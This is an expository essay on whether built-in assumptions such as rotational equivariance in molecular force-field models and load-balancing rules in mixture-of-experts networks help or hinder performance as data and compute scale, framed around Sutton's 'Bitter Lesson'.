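The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week with *A Better Lesson* (2019), and the argument has continued since. One difficulty is that Sutton's own essay says modern vision networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance, and convolution is itself a built-in assumption about images. The tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about transformers. Unless a designer adds position labels, reordering a transformer's inputs just reorders its outputs, so the architecture has an exact symmetry built in.

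*Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) describes an opposing view, sometimes called the "Bittersweet Lesson". On this view, symmetries and conservation laws are truths about the physical world, so models of physics should include them. Sutton's examples don't really count against this, because they mostly concern people's ideas about how to play a game or recognise speech, which could easily be incomplete. A molecule's energy doesn't depend on which way it is facing, and more data won't reveal exceptions to that, as it might for a chess principle.

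### How a wrong assumption can help

A simple estimation problem shows why built-in knowledge might help at first and hurt later. Suppose the true mean of some quantity is 1, and individual measurements vary around it with a variance of 10. The average of n measurements has an expected squared error of 10/n. Now suppose that someone assumes the mean is close to zero and therefore halves the average. This cuts the variance to a quarter, or 2.5/n, but makes the estimate too low by 0.5 on average, which adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the squared error:

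error without halving = 10/n

error with halving = 0.25 + 2.5/n

| Measurements | Without halving | With halving, true mean 1 | With halving, true mean 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.025 |

With 5 measurements, the wrong assumption cuts the error by more than half, because the estimate is so noisy that pulling it towards almost any sensible value helps. With 30, halving the estimate makes no difference to the error. With 100, halving nearly triples the error, and no amount of data can bring the halved estimate's error below 0.25.

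If the true mean is 0, the assumption is correct, and halving always cuts the error to a quarter. The absolute benefit shrinks as measurements accumulate, but halving never does harm. If the assumption is only nearly correct, with a true mean of 0.1, halving helps until there are 3,000 measurements, instead of 30.

This example leaves out the possibility that, in a neural network, enforcing a correct assumption may take a lot of computation and may make a good solution harder for training to reach. So the mathematics supports building in a correct assumption only if doing so doesn't slow training too much.

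### Building in a symmetry

Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged, while the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network is invariant if rotating the input doesn't change the output, and equivariant if the output rotates in the same way as the input. If g is a rotation, x the input and f the network, then

invariant: f(g·x) = f(x)

equivariant: f(g·x) = g·f(x)

An equivariant architecture guarantees this property whatever its weights are. The main alternative is data augmentation, which means training an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of the examples so that it learns the property approximately.

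*Efficient, Equivariant Predictions of Distributed Charge Models* (2026) compares an ordinary network with an equivariant one on a toy problem. Both networks were small and learned to predict vectors pointing to the centre of mass of three points. All the training points lay in one plane, while the test points could be anywhere in three dimensions. The ordinary network did badly on the test because it had never seen rotated examples, but the equivariant one did not have this problem. The ordinary network could eventually learn the task with augmentation, though this usually takes more data and longer training.

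If Sutton is right, this advantage will fade or reverse as data and computation grow. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues tested this in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), using simulated collisions between solid objects. Given a scene at two moments, a model had to predict where every object would be next. They compared a standard transformer with an equivariant one designed to be otherwise as similar as possible.

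When data were scarce, the equivariant model did much better than the standard transformer. Data augmentation closed this gap, provided that training went through the same data thousands of times. But the correct assumption also helped when data were practically unlimited. The researchers varied training compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, and the equivariant model's loss was about half the standard transformer's at every level. According to the curve they fitted, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its loss.

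However, these budgets are measured in theoretical operations. Two models with the same count could differ by as much as a factor of ten in actual training time, and the software for the equivariant model used the hardware less efficiently. Most of the 13-fold advantage could disappear in practice, at least until someone writes better software. The fitted curves also converge slowly and would cross at around 10²⁷ operations, but that is far outside the tested range, and the exponents are too uncertain to tell whether the curves would ever cross.

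Even the standard transformer had some true assumptions built in. Both models moved each object as one rigid piece, which early tests had shown helped substantially, and half of each model's attention heads could attend only to other parts of the same object. The experiment therefore compared two models with a good deal of built-in physics, only one of which also had rotations, reflections and shifts built in.

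### Does the advantage grow?

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, reach a stronger conclusion. They trained networks on up to 34 million molecules to predict energies and forces. All the networks used message passing, in which atoms exchange information with nearby atoms. The loss fell as a power law, in proportion to computation raised to a negative exponent. An exponent larger in magnitude means that the loss falls faster as computation increases. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponents.

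| Network | How it handles rotations | Exponent | Extra computation needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | Not built in | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Built in, using vectors | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Built in, using distances and angles | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | Built in, using more detailed geometric features | 0.403 | 6 times |

If these trends continue, the equivariant networks' advantage will keep growing, the opposite of what Sutton's argument implies. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers shouldn't rely on training to produce symmetry.

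The table doesn't fully support that conclusion, because three of the four networks have the symmetry built in, and their exponents still range from 0.173 to 0.403. Most of the variation must come from other differences between them. One is how much geometric detail they process. More detailed features improved eSEN's exponent, although both versions had the same symmetry. GemNet-OC also lets each message depend on four atoms at once. The most direct comparison for symmetry, between plain message passing and EGNN, shows a much smaller gain.

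Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried encouraging the symmetry with a penalty instead of building it in. They added the model's errors on five rotated copies of each molecule to the loss. Training then took about six times as much computation, and the exponent for computation didn't change. They tested only one such penalty, so a better one might work. Augmentation helped when they reused 1% of the data 100 times, because without it the plain network overfitted. But it only restored the original exponent, and the gap between the plain network and eSEN kept growing.

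Their study leaves out ordinary transformers, which were unstable when the researchers tried to scale them up for this task. The omission is important because the best-known models without built-in symmetry are transformers.

### Models that learn the symmetry

AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 predict the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and AlphaFold 3 also covers other molecules. According to *SeedFold* (2025), AlphaFold 3's structure module is a transformer that lacks AlphaFold 2's built-in rotational and translational invariance and learns from augmented data instead. *SimpleFold* (2025) removed more of the specialised design, including AlphaFold 2's computationally heavy pair representations, and still reported that performance scaled well. A successful model therefore doesn't need the symmetry built in, but these systems don't establish whether removing it helped, because AlphaFold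 3 differs from AlphaFold 2 in many other ways.

Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, studied what an ordinary transformer learns in place of built-in physical assumptions. They trained it to predict energies and forces from the coordinates and types of a molecule's atoms, without building in the symmetry or the usual rule that only nearby atoms interact.

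The model learned to attend less to distant atoms. In its early layers, attention fell roughly with the square of the distance, as electrostatic forces do, and dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms, where designers usually set a cutoff by hand. In later layers, the range of attention grew for isolated atoms and shrank for crowded ones. A fixed cutoff would have prevented the model from learning this adaptive range, though this analysis doesn't show whether it improves predictions.

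The model also came close to learning the rotational symmetry. The researchers compared the forces it predicted for a rotated molecule with its original predictions rotated by the same amount. The average cosine similarity was above 0.99, which corresponds to an average angle of less than about 8 degrees. An equivariant network, by contrast, has no such error apart from rounding.

With 1 billion parameters, the transformer was competitive with a 6-million-parameter eSEN trained on the same data with the same number of operations. It was also faster to train and run, because current chips and software suit transformers. The comparison used only one compute budget, so it doesn't show which model improves faster with more compute, which may be why it seems to conflict with Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's results. Kreiman and colleagues also pretrained the transformer to predict positions, energies and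 forces as a sequence, while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's plain network had no such stage, so a better training method may make up for a missing assumption.

Transformers may also learn some rotational structure easily. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to classify three-dimensional shapes from augmented examples. It needed only a few augmented copies to learn to ignore shifts and changes of scale, and somewhat more for rotations. Combinations of these were harder to learn to ignore. Transformations that change angles, such as shearing, required far more copies and still gave worse results.

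This ranking probably reflects how attention works. A head compares two points using something close to a dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. The points (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a dot product of 1, and rotating both by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−1, 1), whose dot product is still 1. A shear that adds the second coordinate to the first gives (1, 0) and (2, 1), whose dot product is 2. Rotating the shapes barely changed the trained model's attention patterns. The transformer had learned this symmetry from data, but its architecture made it unusually easy to learn. Its success with rotations is therefore weak evidence that training will discover other kinds of structure.

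### The evidence in 2026

Newer work hasn't settled the dispute. *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (2026) removed built-in geometric features from models of different sizes trained on different amounts of data. The features helped less as the models and datasets grew, and sometimes eventually made the models worse. This is what Sutton would expect. Removing individual components is also a more direct test than comparing whole architectures.

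*Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) used a training objective to encourage the symmetry in an ordinary transformer. Increasing the training data from 1 million to 4 million molecules reduced the symmetry error by 48% and improved performance by 40–60%. More data would probably improve both, so this doesn't show that the better symmetry caused the better predictions. But how a model learns the symmetry does matter, because larger models did worse than smaller ones when trained with augmentation alone.

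Other researchers continue to build the symmetry in. *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (2026) made training such models 5 to 10 times faster, which weakens the objection that they require too much compute. According to the paper, further progress in materials discovery is likely to come more from better data and architectures than from scale alone.

Some models combine built-in and learned structure. *Zatom-1* (Morehead, Cretu and colleagues, 2026) uses a deliberately simple transformer for both molecules and materials. It learns to handle rotations of molecules from augmented data. For crystals, it omits the ordinary coordinates and describes each repeating cell by its side lengths, its angles and the relative positions of its atoms. None of these changes when the crystal rotates, so the assumption about rotation is built into the inputs rather than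 the architecture.

The effect of the amount of data also seems less simple than in the example with the mean. Small experiments in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (2026) suggest that built-in symmetry may matter most when data are scarce, as expected. But *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* reports findings in which augmentation gave better accuracy with little data, while built-in symmetry made performance improve faster as the amount of data increased. The tutorial also notes that exact constraints can make training harder, which could explain why a correct assumption doesn't always help at first.

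The result of a comparison also depends on what is held equal. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), on particle physics, recommends letting each architecture use its own best size, amount of data and training settings within a shared budget. That budget could be operations, hours on a chip, energy or the number of distinct examples, and the choice may change the ranking. It probably does for symmetry, since equivariant models look best when distinct examples or theoretical operations are limited, but ordinary transformers look better when time on current hardware is limited.

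Overall, the evidence doesn't support Sutton's advice to leave symmetries out. But it suggests that a true assumption isn't always worth building in, because a general method may learn nearly the same thing with less engineering.

### Sharing work among experts

Designers of mixture-of-experts models face the opposite problem, because nobody knows the right way to divide language among experts. If training has complete freedom, the router tends to favour a few experts early on. Those experts then get more training, which makes the router favour them even more. Designers therefore add a load-balancing penalty. For N experts, it is

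penalty = N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

Here fᵢ is the share of word fragments that the router sends to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability it gives that expert. Suppose there are four experts and each fragment goes to one of them. If the router divides the fragments equally and gives each expert an average probability of ¼, the penalty is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If it sends every fragment to the same expert with probability 1, the penalty is 4.

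The formula doesn't specify how much text the averages should cover. In large training runs, many chips work in parallel, each on a small batch of perhaps a few documents. Most software formerly calculated the penalty separately for each batch. Qiu, Huang and colleagues argue in *Demons in the Detail* (2025) that this makes the constraint much stricter than intended.

Suppose two experts process two small batches of equal size, one of computer code and one of literature. One expert takes all the code and the other takes all the literature. If the penalty is based on averages within each batch, it is 2, the maximum, because one expert does all the work in that batch. If the averages are taken across both batches, the penalty is 1, the minimum, because each expert does half the work.

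Requiring strict balance within each small batch clearly over-specifies how a model should use its experts. Language doesn't require every document to use them equally, though using all of them is a reasonable goal. Qiu and colleagues measured balance over more text by sharing the counts between chips. In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, balancing over 512 sequences instead of 4 lowered perplexity from 8.167 to 8.038. Models with 15 and 43 billion parameters also improved, and the 15-billion-parameter model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 48.1% to 54.3%.

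Experts also specialised more under the looser rule. Under the strict rule, experts handled different subjects at similar rates, and none had a selection frequency above 0.15 on code or mathematics. Under the looser rule, many exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. The router sent three kinds of Chinese text to many of the same experts, and sent code mostly to different ones. These differences in routing don't show that the neurons inside the experts became easier to understand, because routing alone can make neurons look selective.

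The larger batch helped because it no longer required balance within each narrow group of documents, not because an average over more text is less noisy. Qiu and colleagues tested this by calculating the balance from a random sample of the large batch. The sample was as small as the original batches but contained a much wider mix of text. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full large batch.

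This is probably the clearest example so far of a constraint blocking something useful. With the task, architecture and number of active experts unchanged, loosening one rule produced a better model and a division of labour that the rule had suppressed.

### When training doesn't find the right division

The constraint may still be worth keeping in some form. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) studied artificial tasks with a known ideal division of labour. Each task had between 2 and 32 rules, and the network received a label identifying which rule applied. In the simplest tasks, each rule combined two numbers in a different way. The modular networks had one module per rule, so ideally each module would learn exactly one rule.

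Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks of four kinds. The first was a single large network. The second had modules and learned when to use each. The third also learned this, but could use only the rule label to choose. In the fourth, the researchers assigned one module to each rule by hand.

The networks with modules assigned to rules by hand performed best in most comparisons, especially when there were many rules. Networks that learned how to divide the rules among their modules beat the single large network only by a small margin. Some of their modules did almost nothing while others covered several rules, and this imbalance got worse as the number of rules grew. Choosing modules based only on the rule label helped somewhat but didn't solve the problem.

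These networks could represent the ideal division, so the failure was in training. More data might not have fixed it, because every training step already used new examples. The researchers didn't tune the training settings for each network, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. Still, this is good evidence that training won't always find a useful organisation just because the architecture allows it.

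The hand-made division worked because it matched how the researchers had generated the data. Real tasks rarely come with a list of rules. *I Have an Attention Bridge to Sell You* (2024) compared translation systems with the same computing budget, some of which had separate modules for different languages. An ordinary transformer usually matched or beat the modular systems. The only modular design that beat it used a shared encoder to read every language and a separate decoder to write each one. Languages have a lot in common, and a module that handles only one can't learn from the others. The experiments were small, so larger systems might behave differently.

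Load balancing across a large, varied batch builds in a weaker assumption than either of these designs. It requires the model to use all its experts, but what each expert does is learned in training. That seems a sensible compromise when designers know that dividing the work would help but don't know how to divide it.

### Strength, timing and reversibility

Whether an assumption helps depends on its strength, as well as on its truth and the amount of data and computation available. In the example with a true mean of 1, halving the average was an arbitrary choice. The best multiplier is about 0.33 with 5 measurements, 0.75 with 30 and 0.91 with 100, so the best constraint gets weaker as evidence accumulates. Calculating these multipliers requires knowing the true mean, so in practice researchers have to try several strengths and test the results on new data.

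Weakening a constraint that targets the wrong thing doesn't help much. When Qiu and colleagues halved the weight of the strict balancing penalty, perplexity fell only from 8.167 to 8.154, about a tenth of the improvement from widening the penalty's scope. Cutting the weight to an eighth was no better. In another run, they combined the looser, wider-scope penalty with a very weak version of the strict one. This recovered part of the speed lost to uneven work between chips and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795. A constraint added for the hardware's sake can therefore do little harm to the model's predictions if it is weak enough.

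Qiu and colleagues also changed the rule partway through training, which tests both timing and reversibility. Each run lasted 100,000 steps.

| Rule for balancing experts | Perplexity at the end |
|---|---|
| Strict throughout | 7.383 |
| Strict, then loose after 50,000 steps | 7.322 |
| Strict, then loose after 30,000 steps | 7.297 |
| Strict, then loose after 10,000 steps | 7.283 |
| Loose throughout | 7.199 |
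| Loose, then strict after 50,000 steps | 7.373 |

Loosening the rule always helped, and doing so earlier helped more. But even when the strict rule applied for only the first tenth of training, the model recovered just over half of the difference in the remaining 90,000 steps. Qiu and colleagues think this is because routing choices settle early. Sparse autoencoders that started with too few active entries had a similar problem. By contrast, starting dense and gradually tightening the limit, as Gao and colleagues did with weights, leaves early training unconstrained.

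In the last row, switching from the loose rule to the strict one after 50,000 steps removed about 95% of the advantage, so starting without a harmful constraint isn't enough if it is imposed later. The researchers reported how the loss and the balance changed after each switch, but not whether experts gained or lost their specialities. Measuring that would show whether the loose rule restored the missing division of labour or improved the model in some other way.

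A correct constraint can sometimes be added late in training without much harm. In physics, forces follow from how energy changes with position, but a model that predicts forces and energy separately can violate this relationship. When Kreiman and colleagues simulated molecules with such a model, the total energy drifted when it should have stayed constant. They then fine-tuned their transformer to calculate forces from its predicted energy, and the total energy stayed nearly constant in simulations of five molecules. The fine-tuning was less stable than ordinary training, and five molecules is a small test. But Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also recommend adding the constraint at the end, because predicting forces directly for most of training takes much less compute and the model can still learn to satisfy the exact law afterward.
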